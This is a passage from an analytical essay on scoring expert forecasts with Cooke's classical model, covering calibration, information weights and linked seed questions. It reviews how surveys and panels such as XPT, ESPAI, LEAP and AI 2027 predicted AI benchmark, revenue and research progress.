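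Differences between high scores mean very little. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.8 isn't a sign of better calibration than 0.4. Hanea and Nane advise treating all scores above about 0.05 as good and ignoring finer distinctions. But in the classical model these distinctions affect the weights, which are proportional to the scores. If two perfectly calibrated experts are equally informative and their scores are independent, one will get at least twice the other's weight about half the time, purely by chance.

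### The information score

To score informativeness, the analyst first sets a background range for each question. This is the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value (if known), extended by 10% of its length at each end. For something that can only run from 0 to 100, such as a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead. Someone who knew nothing might spread probability evenly over this range. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from that even spread:

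information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the fraction of the background range that interval k covers. The formula assumes that the expert's probability is spread evenly within each interval, since the three quantiles don't show where in the interval she would put it.

Suppose A gives quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 for a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The four intervals cover 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 of the range, and A's information score is 0.55. B gives 20, 26 and 32. B's intervals cover 0.20, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.68, for a score of 1.61, about three times A's. The analyst averages each expert's scores across the seed questions. The true value affects a score only when it lies outside everyone's quantiles and stretches the range.

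An expert can earn a high information score even with a wide range from the 5% to the 95% quantile. In Hanea and Nane's example, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 earn 1.15, about the same as 40, 50 and 60, because the first set puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. An expert's score also depends on her colleagues' answers, since one extremely high answer widens the background range and raises everyone else's score. When answers span more than about four powers of ten, as forecasts of computing power might, Hanea and Nane recommend working with logarithms.

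### Weights and the weighted mixture

An expert's combined score is her calibration score times her information score if her calibration score is at least the cut-off α, and zero otherwise. Her weight is her combined score divided by the sum of all the experts' combined scores.

Suppose B's average information score is three times A's, as in the benchmark example. A's calibration score is about 33,000 times B's, so A still gets 99.99% of the weight. Cooke intended calibration to outweigh informativeness in this way. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, according to Colson and Cooke, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges. Informativeness matters mainly when two experts have similar calibration scores.

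The cut-off ensures that an expert who wants the highest score over a long series of questions can do no better than state what she believes. This is a long-run version of the property that makes the Brier score proper. The mathematics doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so Cooke tries each possible value and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, a single expert got all of it.

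Cooke insists that giving experts zero weight doesn't mean rejecting them, since a smaller group may already cover what they know. Zero-weight experts also still affect the background ranges. Hanea and Nane cite a study of melting ice sheets in which removing one zero-weight expert lowered the combined forecast's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, though by their own advice a difference like that means little.

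To combine the forecasts, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities at every value:

F(x) = Σ wₑ Fₑ(x),

where wₑ is the weight of expert e and Fₑ(x) is the probability she gives to the true value being x or less. Suppose A and B give their earlier quantiles (30, 50, 70 and 20, 26, 32) for a target question. A gives a 50% chance that the true value exceeds 50, and B gives about 4%. Equal weights produce 27%. The classical model's weights produce 50%, since almost nothing of B's forecast remains.

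Averaging the experts' quantiles hides their disagreement. With equal weights, the average of A's and B's 5% quantiles is 25 and the average of their 95% quantiles is 51. The mixture of their distributions runs from about 20 to 69, which better reflects that one of them may be badly wrong. Cooke found that averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

The mixture is also a set of quantiles, so an analyst can score it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. Researchers disagree on the separate issue of whether these weights produce better forecasts than equal weights on new questions.

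### When one surprise causes many misses

All of this treats B's six misses as six separate pieces of evidence. That is a mistake if one surprise caused most of them.

An expert might think, correctly, that there is a 5% chance of a breakthrough that would raise AI scores on all ten benchmarks. She sets each 95% quantile so that the true value will exceed it only if the breakthrough happens. Her 95% quantile is then exactly right for every benchmark. But if the breakthrough happens, all ten true values will fall in her top interval, and her calibration score will be less than one in a trillion.

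Cooke knows that the score assumes independence, and defends this as something the client wants. If an expert's first few ranges all missed, she might learn to widen the rest, but a client would prefer an expert who didn't need to learn that during the study. This is a fair reason to prefer A to B as an adviser, but six linked misses are still weaker evidence against an expert than six unrelated ones.

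A rough correction is to replace N with the effective number of seeds, which is the number of independent seeds that would carry the same amount of evidence. If B's ten seeds carry the evidence of only three, 2N × I falls from 24.4 to 7.3, and B's score rises to about 0.06. With B still three times as informative as A, and no cut-off that excludes B, the weights change a great deal:

| Effective number of seeds | A's calibration score | B's calibration score | B's weight |
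|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.00002 | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.007 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 36% |

With three effective seeds, the combined chance that the target value exceeds 50 drops from 50% to 42%. An analyst who could choose the effective number after seeing the scores could therefore raise or lower an expert's weight at will. The standard software has long had a setting for this number, called "calibration power". Hanea and Nane advise using it only to compare studies that have different numbers of seeds.

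*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the setting a statistical basis and a way to estimate it. In its simulations, perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05 about 5% of the time, but they did so 14% of the time with ten strongly linked seeds and 68% of the time with 100. The problem worsened because adding linked seeds increased the apparent evidence much faster than the real evidence.

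He also examined three real panels, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth. Many of their seeds were the same quantity in different places or periods. For example, eight of the 21 seeds on political violence were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. He estimated that the 18 to 21 seeds in each study were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for this raised individual experts' scores, sometimes above 0.05, but didn't change the overall conclusion about any of the panels.

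A more serious problem for AI forecasts is that one set of outcomes can't separate a shared surprise from a shared bias. B's six misses could mean that AI progress happened to be unusually fast that year, or that B always underestimates it. Both explanations predict the same counts. Calleo concludes that only outside information can settle this, such as how much the same quantities varied in earlier periods. For AI, the most useful evidence would be forecasts from several different years, because bad luck would be an unlikely explanation if B were too low every time.

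A fairer calibration score also doesn't necessarily give better weights. In Calleo's simulations, forecasts with the corrected weights did about as well on new questions as forecasts with the original weights, or slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for every expert, but the experts who lost most of their weight were mostly ones who deserved to. The correction matters more for deciding whether a panel was badly calibrated than for weighting its experts.

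### Why AI benchmarks are linked

One system usually sets the best score on many benchmarks at once. More computing power, better training methods and more data improve its mathematics, coding and general knowledge together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far one number could describe each AI model. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

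If this is roughly right, a forecast of ten benchmarks is largely one forecast of C repeated ten times. A forecaster who expects C to grow at half its actual rate will guess too low on every benchmark except those where scores stay near 0 or 100%. The formula has exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than it predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images.

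More recent data show the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed July 2026 results for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including some that imitate paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. The leading factor also followed the models' release dates quite closely, as one would expect if general progress over time drives most of it.

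The XPT's benchmarks included MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation across these two and three other benchmarks, though it had complete results for only 19 models. In the XPT, both groups of forecasters underestimated progress on all four of the AI benchmarks that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted. They overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Their AI misses look more like one error about AI than four unrelated ones.

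By Calleo's formula, ten benchmarks provide as much evidence as three independent seeds if the correlation between every pair of forecast errors is a little under 0.6. At that correlation, even a thousand benchmarks would be equivalent to fewer than four independent seeds. If the correlation were 0.79, ten benchmarks would be equivalent to about two.

Zhu's 0.79, however, is a correlation between the scores of different models, not between forecasters' errors. A forecaster who correctly predicted the general trend would err only on the peculiarities of each benchmark, so her errors would be much less correlated. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between forecast errors on AI benchmarks, so three is a plausible figure rather than an estimate.

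### Choosing seed questions

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, provided there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have at least a day. In practice, ten is still the most common number. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists 49 studies conducted since 2006, each with seven to 21 seeds.

The best seed questions cover the same subject as the target questions and have answers that nobody knows yet but the analyst will soon learn. In the Great Lakes study that Colson and Cooke describe, for example, nine experts estimated how much invasive species were costing fisheries and other users of the lakes. They also answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the weight of the commercial catch in 2006, which official reports published only after the interviews. Many of the 41 target questions concerned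 the same quantities in 2025, or what they would have been if the species had never arrived. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion.

If such questions are not available, Hanea and Nane consider it reasonable to use either past data on the same subject that the experts haven't seen or future data on a neighboring subject. Past data on a neighboring subject is a last resort. A seed question should make the expert weigh several sources of uncertainty, as the target question does, rather than test memory. Anyone who helped write the seed questions can't be on the panel.

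Past data is a particular problem for AI, because experts follow the field and may remember published scores. A question about next year's results avoids this. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%. An expert who thinks AI will nearly solve a benchmark may want to give 100% as her 95% quantile, which leaves no room for the 5% chance of a higher value. Hanea and Nane report that analysts usually fix such answers by moving them slightly, but it's better to choose a benchmark that nobody expects AI to solve by the deadline.

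The seeds most relevant to a target question about AI capabilities are other questions about AI capabilities, but these are also the least independent of each other. A good compromise would mix benchmark scores with questions about company revenue, electricity use, new laws and reported accidents, and spread them over several years. Even these would not be fully independent, since very fast AI progress could affect all of them. Calleo recommends recording what each seed measures, where and when, because an analyst needs this information to estimate the links between seeds later.

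### Surveys that didn't ask for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles

Many XPT questions fit the classical model with little change. Participants gave five quantiles, which produce six intervals with expected shares of 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, so the chi-square distribution has 5 degrees of freedom. But the XPT has too few AI questions whose answers are known and have different causes.

ESPAI is much harder to score this way. The respondents who gave years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% were giving quantiles of a date, which divide time into four intervals with expected shares of outcomes of 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10. AI systems learned to write a simple sorting program between the 2016 panel's 10% and 50% dates, so this task falls in the second interval. Beating the best Angry Birds players falls in the fourth, because the 90% date passed before AI systems had done it.

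Other tasks can't be placed in an interval yet. If a task's 50% date has passed, its 90% date hasn't, and AI still can't do it, the true date could fall in either of the last two intervals. Leaving such tasks out would bias the counts toward early dates. The scorer can instead treat all dates after today as one interval for each task. The expected shares then differ between tasks, so the chi-square formula no longer applies. But the scorer can use the panel's own probabilities to simulate thousands of sets of outcomes, then count how often they fit those probabilities as badly as the real outcomes do.

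The other half of the ESPAI respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, which are yes-or-no forecasts. Cooke's 1991 book includes a version of the model for these. According to Hanea and Nane, this version has rarely been applied, needs many more seeds, and shouldn't be mixed with the quantile version. It needs more seeds because a small set would often fail to reveal an expert's error. Suppose the events that she gives a 10% chance happen 20% of the time. In a set of ten such events, there is still a 38% chance that no more than one happens. She would also need a separate set for each of the other probabilities she uses. With few questions, the Brier and logarithmic scores are more practical.

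An analyst could try to avoid these problems by fitting a curve to each respondent's three points and reading off the 5% and 95% quantiles. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses such curves. But ESPAI respondents never gave those two quantiles, so the values would depend on the type of curve the analyst chose, and a few misses in the outer intervals can sharply lower a calibration score, as they did for B.

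Curves also need to allow for the possibility that an event never happens. A later round of LEAP did this by splitting the question in two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened. Someone who answers 80% and then gives 2050 as the even-odds year is giving a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

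Each ESPAI respondent saw only a few tasks, so an analyst can at most pool the answers to all 32 tasks and score the panel as if it were one expert. Even then, the tasks that ChatGPT was the first to perform should count as considerably fewer than five independent seed questions.

The classical model is least suited to the probabilities of human extinction, which have attracted the most attention. Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. They cite two experiments in which people who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related.

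## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

The AI panels have produced too few independent results to support a full set of Cooke's scores, so we have to read the record question by question. Since 2022, AI's abilities have mostly grown faster than the panels' central forecasts. A forecaster who turns out too slow may have made any of three mistakes:

- **Her medians are too late**, or too low if the question is about a score. If most outcomes fall on the fast side of them, she should move her forecasts.
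- **Her ranges are too narrow.** Too many outcomes fall outside them, perhaps equally often at each end. She should widen the ranges and leave the medians alone.
- **She extrapolates the wrong quantity.** She may start from an outdated figure, for example, or treat test scores as a measure of usefulness. Moving or widening her forecasts would then help only by luck.

Most published results give only medians. Medians can show that a panel underestimated how fast AI would progress, but checking whether its ranges were well calibrated requires the other quantiles. Recognizing that forecasters predicted the wrong quantity usually requires their written reasons.

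### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, XPT participants forecast the best AI scores on three benchmarks about two years ahead: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. They also forecast the year of the first olympiad gold medal, which came three years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

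| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

For the benchmarks, this probability is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have a tiny probability. If so, the four outcomes fell at about the 57th, 75th, 79th and 91st percentiles of the experts' forecasts. All four were inside the experts' 90% range, and the QuALITY score was close to their median. For the superforecasters, the percentiles were the 80th, 91st, 93rd and 98th, so one outcome was outside their 90% range and two others were near its upper end.

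How bad these results are depends on how closely the four questions are linked. If they were independent, all four outcomes would land in the top fifth of a calibrated forecaster's distributions only about once in 600 tries. If one cause drove all four, it could happen as often as one time in five. The superforecasters' medians were probably too low, but four AI questions from one tournament are too few to be sure. The experts' results would not be unusual if a single surprise had affected all four questions.

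The comparison between the groups has the same weakness. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If the questions together provide only as much evidence as a single question, the odds are about 2.8 to 1.

Forecasts of climate technology also give some reason to doubt that the experts' lead on AI came from understanding AI. Both groups expected more progress than occurred, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Different experts answered the climate questions, but if specialists generally tend to expect fast progress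 in their own field, that would explain both results.

### A Millennium Prize problem, decades early

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even his most skeptical colleagues in computer science would have said such an event would be the time to panic.

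Few forecasters expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem as early as 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites the December 2024 ESPAI, in which over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. He describes this as the date by which they thought AI would solve such a problem. The ESPAI question is slightly different, which makes the forecasting error larger. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report, it was about when AI could feasibly solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, so the 2026 solution was feasible by about September 2025, nine months after the survey.

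The researchers may even have been moving in the wrong direction. In 2023 their combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. If Todd's figure was calculated by combining answers the same way, they pushed the date back by four years during a period of rapid progress.

Scoring this forecast requires the probability the researchers gave to the following year or two, which can't be worked out from a median of 2054 alone. Their answers on high-level machine intelligence allow a rough estimate. In 2023 they gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the wait for 50% was about six times the wait for 10%. If their mathematics forecast had the same ratio, they gave a 10% chance by about 2030 and at most a few percent to what happened. The result would then be about as surprising as the olympiad medal was to the superforecasters. But this is one of 39 tasks in the survey, and Todd picked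 it because it was surprising, so a fair verdict on this ESPAI round would need all 39.

LEAP's experts looked much less surprised. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts of 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter. These three forecasts now have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49. But at a constant rate, a 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year. Scoring the question in 2026, long before its deadline, also favors experts who gave high probabilities.

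Forecasts with nearer deadlines did badly. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance for that year, even though the event was only a few months away and they knew about all the recent progress. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew just 17 forecasters, whose median was December 2035. They gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030, but their question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for years.

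Knowing a lot of mathematics doesn't seem to have done much to stop people from underestimating AI. OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems that October, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses. One mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction".

### Benchmarks that overtook LEAP's forecasts

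LEAP panelists have had several chances to forecast AI scores a year or so ahead. The results so far are these:

| Measure | Asked | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | From August 2025 | 32% (Todd, above most panelists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming) | November–December 2025 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
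| 80% time horizon (length of software tasks) | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

All three questions ask for the best result so far, so results before the deadline can only prove a forecast too low. Even allowing for this, the programming forecast was poor. The median expert expected a best result of 33% by the end of 2030, but according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that almost immediately.

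The programming benchmark is noisy because its hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's 33% is five problems, and the experts' 14% is about two. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six, so luck could account for much of that gap. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems. A model with a 20% chance on each would solve eight or more only about 0.4% of the time. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026.

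METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts'.

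The experts' longer-range answer is harder to defend. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the fall of 2027, but the median expert gave eight hours an even chance only by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Medians from separate questions needn't be exactly consistent, but the gap suggests that many experts followed the trend for eight months and then assumed it would slow down sharply. This is the clearest case in LEAP of an assumption about the trend making a median too late.

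Todd made a similar assumption about benchmarks. AI had been improving faster since 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

He also blames a mistake about the scale, an example of extrapolating the wrong quantity. On an S-shaped curve like the one Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, equal gains in capability produce roughly equal steps in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. A rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. On a benchmark where AI has barely started to score, using the wrong scale can therefore turn a correct view of AI progress into a bad forecast. Suppose a score has gone from 2% to 4% in three months. A forecaster who adds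 two percentage points a quarter will expect 12% a year later, while one who adds 0.71 a quarter to the log-odds will expect 42%.

### A survey that came close

The AI Digest volunteers did much better. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe 421 respondents who answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, all forecasting the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their medians with the results:

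| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On average the scores rose about 15% more than the volunteers expected. Their medians were almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice, so they show little sign of the other panels' tendency to expect progress later than it came. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain, since it covers five of the seven tasks and nobody had tested two of the strongest models. The starting scores also complicate the comparison, because some volunteers answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to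 24% partway through the survey.

The volunteers were an unusual group. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The volunteers' success may therefore owe less to their views on when such AI will arrive than to the questions, which gave a starting score for each benchmark and asked about only one year.

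Respondents badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a full year. A few respondents may have forecast total sales for 2025 instead, which would be lower, but of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly meant the annualized rate and only two meant the total.

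A bigger problem was the starting figure. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of the December figure would have been $21.8 billion. On a proportional scale, the old baseline therefore explains about half of the miss. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had reasoned from two- or threefold growth.

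Superforecasters repeated the second error a year later. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

The volunteers also forecast OpenAI's official risk ratings for its models, with mixed results. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

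### The pace of *AI 2027*

Unlike a panel forecast, *AI 2027* tells one story of rapid progress and attaches no probabilities to it. Its creators at the AI Futures Project grade it by pace. If a quantity takes 15 months to reach a level that it reaches in ten months in the scenario, the pace is about 67%. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

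These percentages depend heavily on how they combine the results. The 65% is an average across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median prediction is at 84%. They think the category average is the better guide, but changing the method moved the result as much as the new data did.

The forecast's accuracy varied widely from one measure to another. The SWE-bench score barely rose in the first months. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than AI companies do in the scenario. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Revenue then moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest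 AI company in the scenario at that time.

METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the project's model should have predicted, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the project's published graph, where an error made the curve rise too fast. A critic could fairly judge the project by the published curve, because that is the one readers saw.

It would be unfair to count 75% as a failure because, as Todd points out, the scenario was its creators' single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. It also came much closer than the LEAP experts whose forecast for 2030 proved wrong within weeks. But forecasters' grades of their own work always deserve some suspicion, especially when they also have to estimate the quantity being graded. For example, they rated AI's speedup of AI research as behind schedule in February mainly because they had lowered their estimate of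 its starting value.

By November the same quantity was ahead of schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. This doesn't contradict the 75%, which is an average over many other things.

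The result surprised them as well. In forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff. The most bullish of them had previously given this an even chance before 2029. But METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, and at that level there would be little for the model to explain.

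### From test scores to useful work

The best evidence that forecasters have expected too much of AI comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Machine-learning researchers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, economists had predicted 39%, and the developers themselves 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

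The most likely explanation is that the forecasters judged by what AI could do on short, self-contained problems. In a large project, a developer also has to explain the task, check the answer and fix whatever doesn't fit. If so, they extrapolated the wrong quantity, and an earlier median or a wider range would not have been the right fix. The result was soon out of date. Data that METR published in February 2026 pointed to a speed-up, though so many developers refused to do tasks without AI that METR considered the figures unreliable.

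Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on the economy's output or employment by 2026. Todd, who agreed with them, finds no such effect so far. AI's use at work has grown a little faster than they expected. Most of LEAP's forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

A forecaster needs separate evidence for each step from test scores to revenue and from revenue to economic growth. The AI Digest volunteers predicted test scores accurately but greatly underestimated revenue. In the same year, the experts in METR's trial greatly overestimated how much time AI would save. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, becoming more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI in general could not have corrected both.

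### Were the ranges too narrow?

A panel's median forecast can be far off even if the panel gave a fair probability to what happened. In LEAP, about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A mixture of all their distributions, like the one Cooke recommends, would therefore be about 1.4 times as wide (in standard deviation) as a typical expert's. The published medians leave out both kinds of spread.

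On the programming benchmark, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. A score of 33% or even 53% in 2025 came much earlier than most of the panel expected, but some members clearly thought fast progress was likely. The results so far are good evidence that LEAP's medians were too low, but weak evidence about its ranges.

Todd gives a small test of one panelist's ranges. The outcomes fell within the range for three of his five formal forecasts, and in the other two, progress was faster than he predicted. If he meant each range to have a 50% chance of containing the outcome, three out of five is a good result. If he meant 90%, a calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two of the five about 8% of the time. Five linked questions are too few to show whether he was well calibrated.

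The strongest evidence that ranges were too narrow comes from the AI Futures Project's model, which assigned less than 4% to an event three months before it happened. A distant horizon can't explain that miss. The XPT superforecasters are the next most likely to have set their ranges too narrowly, since the olympiad result fell outside their 90% range, but moving their medians would also have brought it inside. Nobody can tell whether the ESPAI ranges were too narrow until someone calculates the probabilities that the 2024 respondents gave for the next two years on every task. The 2016 respondents did predict about the right number of milestones, which is why Alexander called their overall forecast "just right".

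### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd compares the main groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, though "only a little", since what they expected in six months took six to 18. He rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

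His choice of questions exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Several questions have deadlines at the end of 2026 and already count as misses because AI beat the forecast early. Forecasts that are on course to prove too high, as his own revenue forecast may be, will not count as misses until the deadline. He would probably not have chosen his most striking example, the Millennium Prize problem, if it were still unsolved.

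The questions are also closely linked, because FrontierMath, the programming benchmark, the time horizon and the Millennium problem all depend on how capable the best models are. Revenue and use at work depend on both that and customer demand. Together, these questions probably amount to fewer than three independent results. Much of the surprise may come from one development, the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks one of her own 2023 forecasts as false and gives these models as the main reason.

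Alexander cites Todd's list when he calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where methods that work elsewhere fail. He adds that some forecasting experts see nothing to explain, which would be reasonable if the misses all came from one burst of progress. But XPT participants underestimated AI progress in 2022, before ChatGPT, and LEAP panelists underestimated it three years later, after they had seen the earlier misses. At least two separate surprises in the same direction make a shared bias more likely than bad luck, though not certain.

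Not much of Todd's ranking of the groups within the panels still holds, though it fits their earlier forecasts better. The public does come last on the time horizon, predicting that AI will reach eight-hour tasks in 2037. But superforecasters predicted a slightly longer horizon than experts did for the end of 2026, and expected AI to reach eight hours two years sooner. The experts' advantage was clear in the XPT, and the institute found in late 2025 that experts still tended to predict more progress when the groups disagreed. By the spring of 2026 that advantage had disappeared, at least on the time horizon.

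His verdict on company leaders is the least secure. If a leader predicts something within six months and it takes 18, progress was a third as fast as predicted, which is a larger proportional error than the volunteers made on revenue. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled public predictions. Three of the failures were company leaders' predictions about 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human. The site selects the most publicized predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a complete failure. It is hard to see how anyone could rank the leaders reliably, because they chose what to predict, mostly gave no probabilities, and nobody has a complete list of their predictions.

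When progress is fast, a ranking like this one tends to order the groups by how much progress they expected. The order would have looked different if Todd had asked about SWE-bench, where the AI Digest volunteers and *AI 2027* both forecast scores that were too high, or about how much time AI would save developers in early 2025. To show that it understands AI better than another group, a group would have to be closer to the truth on questions where progress was slow as well as those where it was fast. No group has yet done that on a common set of questions.

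## How forecasts of AI dangers can be scored, and how they have done

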